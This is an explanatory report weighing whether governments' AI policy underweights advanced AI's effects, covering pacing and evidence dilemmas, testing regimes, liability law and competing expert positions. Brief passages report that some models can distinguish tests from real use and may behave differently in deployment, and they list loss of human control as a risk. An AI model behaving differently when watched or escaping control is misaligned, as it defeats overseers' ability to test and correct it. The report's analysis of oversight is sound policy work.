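# Whether the Governance of Advanced AI Is Keeping Pace With Its Likely Effects on Society

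## What it means for policy to price in advanced AI

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It became part of ordinary politics after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A little over three years later, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI (models and systems that can do many kinds of task), according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments initiated this series of scientific reviews at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Legislatures have passed some AI laws, and companies have written their own safety policies. Many researchers, officials and heads of AI companies think this response is far too small for the changes that forecasts suggest. Others think that it is about right, that it is aimed at the wrong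 effects, or that governments should learn more before writing any rules.

The usual complaint that governance is not keeping pace with advanced AI is hard to check, because "governance" and "pace" can each mean several things.

### Governance, transformative AI and frontier models

Governance here covers statutes, the agencies that enforce them, technical standards, voluntary agreements and public budgets. Budgets are included because a finance ministry that forecasts ten years of tax revenue is making an assumption about AI's effects, even if unintentionally. This scope is close to common usage. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, includes a definition that covers norms, laws, processes and institutions, both inside and outside government.

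Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. One alternative definition requires a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, while another requires only practically irreversible change that is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life. All these definitions depend on AI's consequences, so people may be able to tell that a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy. The term therefore helps with planning but is nearly useless as a condition for triggering a law.

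Lawmakers who want a trigger for regulation tend to use the frontier model, which in this report means a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given time. Some proposals instead use a fixed amount of computing power, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations during training, and others use a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to design chemical weapons. A rule that covers only the most capable models stops applying to a dangerous model once better ones overtake it. A computing threshold is easy to measure but may become a poor guide to which models have the abilities that worry people. A list of dangerous abilities needs tests that can detect them.

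### Speed, size and coverage

The claim that governance is not keeping pace combines at least three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

One concern is that rules arrive too slowly. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

Officials may be acting promptly but planning for effects that are much too small, for instance by projecting employment and tax receipts as though AI were just another office product.

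The third is about coverage, where rules exist but do not bind what matters. Sometimes the wording is at fault. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where lawmakers regulate a poor proxy for what they care about. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update that figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became steadily worse at keeping computing power from adversaries.

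AI rules that use training compute as a threshold may have the same problem. Developers can now improve a finished model's results by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count. Coverage can also fail because nobody has to comply. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary.

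Keeping the claims separate helps avoid the common mistake of using evidence for one as evidence for another. A parliament could pass an AI statute in six months and still budget as though AI will not affect wages. A treasury could hold a generous reserve against disruption while the country's safety law fails to cover the models people fear. The fact that a law took five years to pass does not, by itself, show whether its drafters underestimated AI.

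### Pricing in, with invented numbers

The claim that the policy response to advanced AI is too small needs a standard of comparison, and the phrase "pricing in" supplies one. The term comes from financial markets, where traders who expect a company to lose a lawsuit sell its shares before the verdict, so that the price already reflects some of the loss. A government prices in advanced AI when it sets laws, budgets and institutions now in proportion to the probability and size of the effects it expects. It underweights an effect when it gives it less weight than its probability and size warrant, and overweights an effect when it gives it more.

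Take an invented country that collects 100 billion a year in taxes on wages. Its economists see a 10% chance that AI displaces enough paid work to cut those receipts by 30%, and a 90% chance that receipts stay where they are. The expected loss is

0.10 × 30 billion = 3 billion,

or 3% of receipts. If the treasury builds its budget on the single most likely outcome, however, it writes down 100 billion, and the expected loss appears nowhere. Nobody has made an arithmetic mistake. The 10% simply has no place in a table with one column.

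Suppose the treasury accounts for this risk and budgets for 97 billion. That figure is right on average, since the small surpluses and large shortfalls would cancel out across many countries facing the same risk independently. But this country will collect either 100 billion or 70 billion. If it collects 70 billion, it will still be 27 billion short, and short again the next year if the loss persists.

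Suppose the example also includes a 20% chance that AI makes workers so productive that wage-tax receipts rise by 15%, which leaves a 70% chance of no change. The expected gain of 3 billion (0.20 × 15 billion) cancels the expected loss of 3 billion (0.10 × 30 billion). The most likely outcome and the average are then both 100 billion, so no other single number would be a better forecast. But the country still has a 10% chance of losing 30 billion a year and no plan for it.

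So a policy can be right on average and still leave a government unprepared for the unlikely case. Improving the average does not fix that, but a contingency plan might. Suppose a replacement tax would recover 20 billion of the missing 30 billion each year, but has a lead time of three years between the decision and the first payment. If the treasury starts work only when receipts fall, it forgoes 60 billion in replacement revenue. If the chance of that fall is one in ten, having the tax ready beforehand is worth about 6 billion (0.10 × 60 billion, ignoring interest). Preparing it makes sense if preparation costs less than that, even though there is a nine-in-ten chance that the tax won't be needed. Economists call this option value, meaning the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more.

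The 6 billion figure depends heavily on warning time, the interval between clear evidence of a serious effect and the effect itself. With one year of warning, the treasury can start a year earlier, and advance preparation is worth only 4 billion. With three years, advance preparation is worth nothing, so the treasury may as well wait. Two economists who agree on the size and likelihood of the loss can therefore disagree about whether to prepare, because one of them expects enough warning to wait.

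In real cases, nobody has an agreed probability to put in place of the 10%, and some effects, such as a loss of privacy or a death, are not naturally measured in money. Hindsight is also of limited help, because the treasury may have been right to prepare even if wage receipts hold up. Pricing in might mean setting up a reserve fund, employing a few dozen officials who understand the technology, or creating a duty to report incidents. It does not always mean more regulation, and where a rule would cost more than the harm it can be expected to prevent, it means not adopting the rule.

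### The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Worries about the timing of regulation are much older than ChatGPT, and the literature offers three names for them that writers often run together.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects arguments that this is happening. Gary Marchant, a law professor, argued that science and technology are accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. He also argued that lawmakers write laws as if circumstances will not change. For example, in 1990 the US Congress set duties for states with polluted air on a graduated scale tied to the ozone standard then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to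 review that standard every five years. When the agency revised it in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed.

The ozone case is a persuasive example of careless drafting, though a more flexible clause might have prevented the problem. The evidence of acceleration is weaker than it looks, at least for the question here. Marchant cites computing power, biological knowledge and patent counts, which measure the technology rather than its effects on people, and a law can lag far behind advances in computer chips without leaving any harm unaddressed.

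The European Union's AI Act is a more recent example. In *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023), published on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog, Tekla Emborg recalled that the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. After ChatGPT's release, negotiators spent the last weeks of talks in 2023 disputing how to treat frontier models. Emborg saw two remedies that can be combined, speeding up oversight and slowing the technology's development or deployment. Letting the Commission change a law's scope by itself would speed up oversight but give elected bodies less say, although Emborg noted that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, could still object or take the power back.

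In his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland gives two reasons why the law should not wait until a technology has visible effects. The first is that officials who start learning late will cause delays and uncertainty when a product is ready to launch. The second is that technologies become "locked in" as other systems come to depend on them, which makes changing course difficult or impossible.

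Lock-in is central to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can steer it easily but cannot foresee its social consequences. By the time they know the consequences, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that steering it is slow and expensive. AI offers clear examples. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall them afterwards. Many applications in healthcare, finance and education also depend on a small number of models, so repairing one after release can disrupt all the services that run on it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the dilemma also applies to legal drafting, because terms are hardest to choose well while a technology is young, and a badly chosen term can do harm once it is law.

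Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" to describe policymakers having to decide before they have enough evidence. Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Evidence about AI comes slowly because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, developers keep much of what they know to themselves, and social effects take time to measure. Companies face the same dilemma. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, without knowing how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would have stopped a novice anyway.

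These ideas describe different problems, as removing one difficulty at a time shows. If a country's parliament could legislate overnight, the pacing problem would largely disappear. Its members still would not know what to enact (the evidence dilemma), and by the time they found out, the technology might be too entrenched to change (Collingridge's dilemma). If the parliament were slow but had perfect foresight, only the pacing problem would remain. If AI stayed easy to steer for decades, Collingridge's dilemma would lose its force, but people could still come to harm while officials gathered data, and rules written too early could still be bad ones. Faster lawmaking, the usual prescription, therefore addresses only part of the problem, and it may worsen the evidence dilemma if it means legislating on less information.

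### Four positions

People who accept all of these difficulties still reach different conclusions about present policy. One group holds that governments are behind and give too little weight to AI's coming effects, so they should act now based on forecasts. A second holds that policy is not behind, because the effects will be smaller or slower than forecasts imply and existing law already handles much of what has appeared. A third thinks governments are focusing on the wrong effects, so doing more of the same would not help. A fourth wants governments to build up their staff, testing and information first and write detailed rules later. Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about questions that evidence can help answer: how large the effects will be and how soon they will come, whether investors are betting on them, how fast governments have moved, how earlier technologies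 came under control, and whether politicians tend to discount or exaggerate large, uncertain effects.

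## The case that policy is behind and underweights what is coming

People who think governments are behind on AI disagree about plenty, including which harms matter most. Most of them still rely on some version of this argument:

1. Very large effects from AI are plausible within a few years.
2. Institutions that could handle such effects take longer than that to build.
3. Present policy would be adequate only if the effects turned out to be small.
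4. So present policy underweights AI's effects.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors made an early version of this case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton are computer scientists who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and their co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They wrote that many experts expected rapid, transformative progress and that society's response was "incommensurate" with that possibility, though they did not predict when AI would transform society. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on making AI safe, and governments to create institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly. They also proposed rules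 that would tighten automatically when AI reached set levels of ability and relax if progress slowed.

Rules of that kind would cost a country fairly little if AI progress stalled, but the numbered argument leaves out cost. Taking a risk into account does not require precautions that cost more than they save, so the argument also needs the premise that some useful preparation is worth its cost. That premise is easy to accept for expert staff, testing and incident reports, which cost little compared with a national budget, but harder to accept for a rule that delays a useful product by a year.

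Of the listed premises, the one about timing matters most, partly because the claim that institutions take "longer than that" depends on it. If very large effects are thirty years away, parliaments have time to watch them develop, and today's policy might be quite reasonable. Uncertainty about the effects would not defeat the premise, which is only that they are plausible. Good evidence that AI's abilities will level off well short of what very large effects require would defeat it, as would good evidence that warning time will be longer than the lead time of the institutions needed.

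### Very large effects within a few years

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give member states a shared account of AI. In its preliminary report of July, the panel (2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, has been doubling every four to seven months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their safety report that AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. If the trend holds, the length of these tasks would grow from half an hour to a 40-hour working week in a little over six doublings, or roughly two to four years.

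In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects more than this, and sooner. He points out that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If more computing power keeps producing more general ability for another year or two, he thinks the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

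All of this evidence concerns what AI can do, which is different from how it will affect society. The UN panel notes that electricity reached factories decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Its evidence on jobs is mixed. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel argues that weak effects today do not rule out large ones later, since firms have to reorganise before output rises. That is fair, but the same delay would also give governments more time to respond.

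The delay doesn't protect anyone from misuse, though. A criminal group can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without retraining its workforce or waiting for the economy to reorganise. The timing premise is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks and other deliberate harm, and least convincing for growth and employment. Bengio and colleagues judged it plausible that progress in AI's abilities up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. That range makes very large effects plausible, but it doesn't particularly support Amodei's timeline of a year or two.

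### How long adequate institutions take

Drafting and passing a major law takes years, and governments also lack staff and information. According to the UN panel, most governments in advanced economies do not have the technical staff to understand rapid change in AI and adapt their rules to it. The governments of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Officials who examine advanced models mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

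Money and legal powers could fix much of this within a couple of years, but they would not by themselves fix the lack of reliable ways to test AI. Bengio and colleagues note that products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give such assurances for AI. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently once people rely on them. Even if a parliament set up a well-funded AI inspectorate next month, its inspectors would have no dependable test to apply. The lack of such a test is the best reason to believe that adequate institutions take a long time to build, because no amount of political urgency can supply one.

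More modest institutions take less time to set up. Several jurisdictions developed transparency and incident-reporting frameworks in the year or so after January 2025, although Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to know how useful these would be.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European specialists whether governments would keep up. They used a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that seeks the range of expert opinion without pushing the experts towards agreement. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 different people. Most worked in universities, think tanks, campaign groups or EU institutions, and only two of the first 22 came from industry. They rated statements on five-point scales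 and could explain each rating in writing.

One statement was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Of the 22 respondents, 18 called this likely or very likely, four were neutral, and none called it unlikely. In the second round, the researchers asked what would keep the EU's AI Act from becoming outdated. Resources for enforcement came first, with 84% rating them important or very important. A definition of AI that avoids naming particular technologies, which is a standard way of trying to make a law last, ranked lower at 61%. While 86% of respondents wanted robust global governance by the end of the decade, only 28% expected it.

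One respondent disagreed that law must always lag behind technology. They thought a law sets out values and expectations that new technologies have to meet, so it can stay useful however fast the technology changes.

The survey is decent evidence of what European AI policy specialists believed in mid-2024, though only about one in seven of those invited took part, and people who choose to work on AI governance may be more likely than others to think there is too little of it. It also provides less evidence about timing than the argument needs. The statement covered ten years rather than a few, and when Ojanen and colleagues asked about AI's impact over the next two decades, only 36% chose the top rating, "transformative".

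Amodei worries that early policy steps are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. A year is a short time for legislation, but at the doubling times the UN panel cites, the tasks AI can complete would become three to eight times longer in that year.

### Whether present policy suits only small effects

Amodei helped bring about current American policy, and he explains why it is so light. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or misbehave dangerously on its own. But nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them, which is an example of the evidence dilemma. Anthropic chose to support transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under this approach, developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Amodei says these measures "are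 not enough" but seemed to be all that was possible.

He thinks the evidence changed in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The UN panel describes the results of companies' tests of models of this kind. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for exceptional security. Firefox's developers made 423 security fixes to the browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The same ability would be valuable to attackers, so the models' developers gave access only to selected organisations.

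That was a responsible decision, but the companies made it on their own. The panel observes that developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, without standard tests or outside verification. A law that requires only disclosure would not stop a less careful company from releasing a similar model to everybody. The public can probably tolerate an occasional bad decision if AI's effects stay small, but if they are very large, one bad decision could be a disaster, and present policy does little to prevent it.

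Amodei would replace this arrangement with one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Developers of models above a threshold of computing power would have to submit them to a qualified third party, which would test for four risks:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological weapons;
- loss of human control over the system;
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three.

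The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The testers could work for a public agency or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei wants protections against political favouritism, because officials could use the power to block products to punish companies they dislike.

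Amodei's proposal faces the measurement problem described above, because nobody has a test for loss of control comparable to the ones aviation inspectors use to check whether a wing will hold. He also concludes, from Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, that a rigid list of requirements can easily put 95% of the compliance effort into things that hardly matter and omit some of the biggest risks. Correcting such a list is much harder for a legislature than for a company, which is presumably why he limits the tests to four areas.

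The UN panel's findings also complicate the premise. The panel concludes that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. Yet it also finds that institutions designed for static models, and for software with a person supervising each step, do not fit AI agents that act on their own. These findings are compatible because liability, inspection and incident reporting are familiar tools, but governments have not yet adapted them to agents or hired enough people to use them. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that present policy, as governments currently apply and fund it, would be adequate only for small effects. Part of the remedy would be better use of powers that governments already hold, which the European specialists also recommended when they put enforcement first.

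### Tax, jobs, civil liberties and drug approval

The argument does not depend on biological weapons or rogue machines, because it also applies to tax systems. The UN panel warns that if AI shifts production from labour to capital, and a few firms in a few countries own that capital, governments that rely on taxing work may run short of revenue. National statistics are also poorly suited to tracking this shift. The panel says that statistical offices need updated methods and more data from AI developers to measure the effects on wages, jobs and productivity.

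Amodei proposes that governments respond in stages, starting by measuring job displacement properly. They could then slow it with incentives for employers to keep staff, and with wage insurance, which makes up the difference for people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support long-term income payments, perhaps financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. It makes sense to start with the cheap steps, because better employment statistics are worth having even if AI displaces hardly anyone. A permanent income scheme is worth its cost only if the losses are large and lasting.

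Some existing civil liberties protections depend on labour being scarce. American agencies can already buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. This gap in the law is older than today's AI, but going through millions of personal records used to take more analysts than any agency could spare, and AI removes that limit. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an unlawful order, while a fleet of autonomous drones might carry it out. Amodei wants lawmakers to close the data gap and ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. Closing the data gap depends least on forecasts, because it seems justified whatever happens to AI.

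In drug approval, underweighting AI would mean too much regulation rather than too little, with patients waiting years for treatments that work. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, partly because regulators assume, with good reason, that many candidates don't work or aren't safe. Amodei expects AI to produce far more candidates, and better ones, which would overload the agencies. He wants them to decide now what evidence they would need to accept, for example, AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. They could then switch as soon as the predictions proved reliable. Someone who dislikes regulation could accept the whole argument and apply it mainly to the drug agencies.

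### Whether AI company heads can be believed

An obvious objection is that people like Amodei profit from being believed. Investors and customers are likely to pay more for a technology that may soon match a country of geniuses. Regulation can also help an established company, because compliance often costs large and small firms about the same. With invented figures, testing that costs 20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in 20 billion, but 10% from a rival that brings in 200 million. Anthropic also plans to back its proposals on testing and job displacement with substantial funding, and Amodei supports tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

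Some of this fits his proposal badly. The computing threshold would exempt small developers, and Anthropic's own models would be among the first to face tests that could keep them off the market, though a rival just above the threshold would still feel the cost more than Anthropic would. Self-interest can also lead a company to oppose rules. Ojanen and colleagues point out that leading AI companies often talk of a race towards human-level AI, and that this talk frequently serves to limit regulatory oversight. A company can use the same forecast to argue for regulation or against it, and either way it has a reason to exaggerate how powerful AI will be and how soon. Such forecasts are therefore the part of a chief executive's testimony to discount most, but they also bear on the argument's most important premise.

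Amodei rejects the suggestion from others in the industry that AI merely needs better marketing. He says people worry because the risks are real. He may be right, but a chief executive with purely commercial motives could say the same thing.

A better reply is that people with less to gain have reached similar conclusions. According to co-chair Maria Ressa in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the UN panel's 40 scientists came from 37 countries and included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised Bengio and colleagues on their safety report. Both groups found that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than governments are adapting.

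However, the *Science* paper and the two reports are not three independent confirmations, because the groups behind them overlap. Bengio led the *Science* paper, chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of the panel's other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the safety report, and both reports use data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the safety report's reviewers, although its writers kept full control of the content. The UN panel also has to take governments into account. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that the panel must balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy.

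The two reports also support only part of what Amodei says, namely that governments lack expertise and that companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Neither recommends a regulator with the power to block releases, because the safety report makes no specific policy recommendations and the UN panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Neither endorses a timetable of a year or two, so the main source for that claim is still Amodei, whose company sells the technology.

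## The case that policy is not behind

The better arguments that AI policy is roughly adequate assume that AI matters. They are objections to particular steps in the case that governments are behind. If AI's effects arrive through slow adoption, governments have longer than a few years to respond. If general law already covers AI, a lack of AI statutes is poor evidence of a gap in the law. And if rules written early do lasting damage, preparing now may do more harm than it prevents.

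### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the adoption argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They could be right even if AI's effects were as large as the Industrial Revolution's, as long as those effects took decades to arrive.

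*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion is the spread of the product among people and organisations. In conference slides with the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals using AI to make simple apps, and a later stage of adaptation.

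A company can release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it needs a suitable product, trained staff and regulatory approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in safety-critical settings to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also think test scores measure methods and are of little use for judging economic impact. The same objection applies to the doubling times that the UN panel cited for software tasks.

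A hypothetical medical AI might need one year of model development, two years to become a product, three years of trials and approval, and nine years to reach most hospitals. If progress in AI halves the time for model development, the whole process takes fourteen and a half years instead of fifteen. This example assumes that AI speeds up only the first stage, though it might also help build the product or analyse the trials. Adoption can also be fast, as it was for chatbots. The argument is strongest for places like hospitals and power stations, where mistakes can do serious harm and somebody has to approve each change.

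Narayanan and Kapoor aim to describe the median outcome and assign no probabilities to it. A government that planned only for the median would repeat the treasury's mistake of leaving an unlikely loss out of the budget. To avoid this, they favour policies that help in several possible futures, including reducing uncertainty about AI and investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They oppose drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), which they think would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his technology blog, they write that market forces will often give companies enough reason to reduce risks, and that safety regulation should fill any gaps.

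The view that AI is a normal technology is hard to refute because it counts even electricity as normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that it can sound almost tautological. They also found it strange that some people seemed to adopt the view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Their reaction is consistent with the view, which is a claim about adoption, so a model's strength or weakness neither supports nor refutes it. Rapid adoption where they expect delay would refute it, for instance if hospitals and banks handed consequential decisions to AI within a year or two of its becoming able to make them.

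According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, the argument does not apply to laws about harms that AI already causes or soon will cause, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Harms that need only one user

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he argued that its cyber and biological risks justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They concede that attackers can use AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient society can become.

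The best evidence for this view comes from software security. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because the people who run a system can examine it more closely than an outsider can. The jump in Firefox's security fixes in April 2026 fits this pattern. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without regulating AI models, and these measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

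Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting AI would achieve much. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that models anyone can use trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license releases and restrict models with public weights. Each new breakthrough would then create pressure for more control, and they ask advocates of restriction to say where they would stop.

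They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's plan for mandatory testing would impose restrictions before harm occurs and burden developers rather than attackers. But a legislature would pass it in the ordinary way, so it belongs near the middle of their scale. They object less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

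This argument is a good answer to the proposal that governments should rely on keeping dangerous models out of circulation, but a much weaker defence of present policy. If a dangerous ability becomes public within months, a hospital has only months of warning, and replacing its old computer systems can easily take longer. Faster spread therefore strengthens the case for preparing in advance.

Kapoor and Narayanan more or less agree. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real risk, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They recall that the first internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they think government help might have reduced the damage. They blame the lack of investment on a federal government with too many veto points and procedures.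 So on misuse they believe governments are behind, and they disagree with Amodei mainly about what governments are behind on.

An AI system acting on its own is a harder case, because nobody has to decide to attack. In a newsletter post of 22 May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They did so despite problems with Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had not checked whether the agents had copied existing code.

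Much of the case for resilience also applies to such agents, since a well-maintained server keeps out programs as well as human intruders. But the threat of prison does not deter a program. Testing before release also matters more here, because it may be a developer's only chance to discover the behaviour before it does damage.

If well-funded defenders kept losing to attackers for years despite early access to the same models, that would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view. They already expect some attacks to succeed against targets such as a badly protected hospital, so an attack of that kind would not count against it.

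### What existing law would do about a crash

In *Law Proofing the Future* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, 2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that the law needed to govern AI mostly exists already. It consists of the common law, which judges develop case by case, and broad statutes against wrongs such as fraud. One of his examples is defamation. ChatGPT once falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required a human author, so a company could be liable for such a statement if it designed the model carelessly, or if it learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

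He also describes a harder case, in which a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. Suppose the other driver is badly hurt and wants compensation.

If somebody was supposed to be supervising the car, she can claim that this person was negligent. Otherwise she has to pursue the manufacturer. The error might have come from a coding choice, from poor training data, or from several subsystems interacting in a way that nobody could have foreseen. A claim that the design was defective usually requires her to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is difficult if nobody knows what went wrong. Dickinson admits that the traditional tools for finding fault falter here, but he thinks that courts have several ways to proceed:

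- They could change nothing. She would then recover only if she could prove fault, and insurance would have to cover the rest.
- They could presume that the manufacturer was careless, if this kind of accident ordinarily happens only through negligence, and make it prove otherwise. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*. In 2013 a court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go ahead although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug with certainty.
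- They could impose strict liability, so that the manufacturer pays whether or not it was at fault.
- They could adopt a test proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all humans and AI systems doing the same task.

Invented numbers show how the Diamantis test would work. Suppose that human drivers crash twice per million miles and self-driving cars once on average, and that the weights are shares of miles driven. While humans do 90% of the driving, the average is

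0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 crashes per million miles.

If manufacturers are judged against the average crash rate, one whose cars crash 1.5 times per million miles passes at first. Once self-driving cars do 90% of the driving, the average falls to 1.1 and the same manufacturer fails. The standard has become stricter without anybody amending a law, which is the sort of adaptability Dickinson admires. But in the early years, a driver injured by one of these cars would get nothing from the manufacturer, even if the car had swerved when the road ahead was empty.

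American consumer protection law would help if the manufacturer had advertised that its cars needed no supervision. The Federal Trade Commission can act against commercial claims that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. That might make the advertising more honest, but the injured driver had not bought the car or relied on an advertisement.

A recall can fix every car with a defect, while a lawsuit over a crash deals only with that crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require a manufacturer to fix a safety defect, which for software may mean an update. Officials first have to notice a pattern, such as cars swerving for no apparent reason, and then check that the update has removed it. Other sector regulators can act too. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars and can suspend them. Dickinson generally trusts courts more than agencies,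 but the claim that existing law is enough is considerably stronger when it includes what agencies can do.

The crash is still a fairly easy case. The product is identifiable, the manufacturer can probably pay, and an agency already knows about cars. But if a criminal used a general-purpose model to shut down a hospital, the victims might never learn which model it was. If they did, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. No American agency has the power over general-purpose models that the highway safety agency has over cars, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

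Liability also loses force when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. If a developer worth 10 billion causes 200 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a twentieth, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Dickinson and Kevin Frazier (2025) make a concession that fits such cases: truly novel, systemic risks may call for targeted, temporary statutes, with the common law as a baseline.

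Dickinson shows convincingly that laws not written specifically for AI also apply to it, so a count of AI statutes understates how much law governs it. He doesn't show that these laws deter harm or compensate victims well enough. The Toyota ruling let plaintiffs continue without identifying the bug, but it didn't decide the case in their favor. His position would look much weaker if people with serious injuries kept losing because they couldn't trace an error through a neural network, or if developers went on taking the same risks after paying damages.

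### Rules that outlast their reasons

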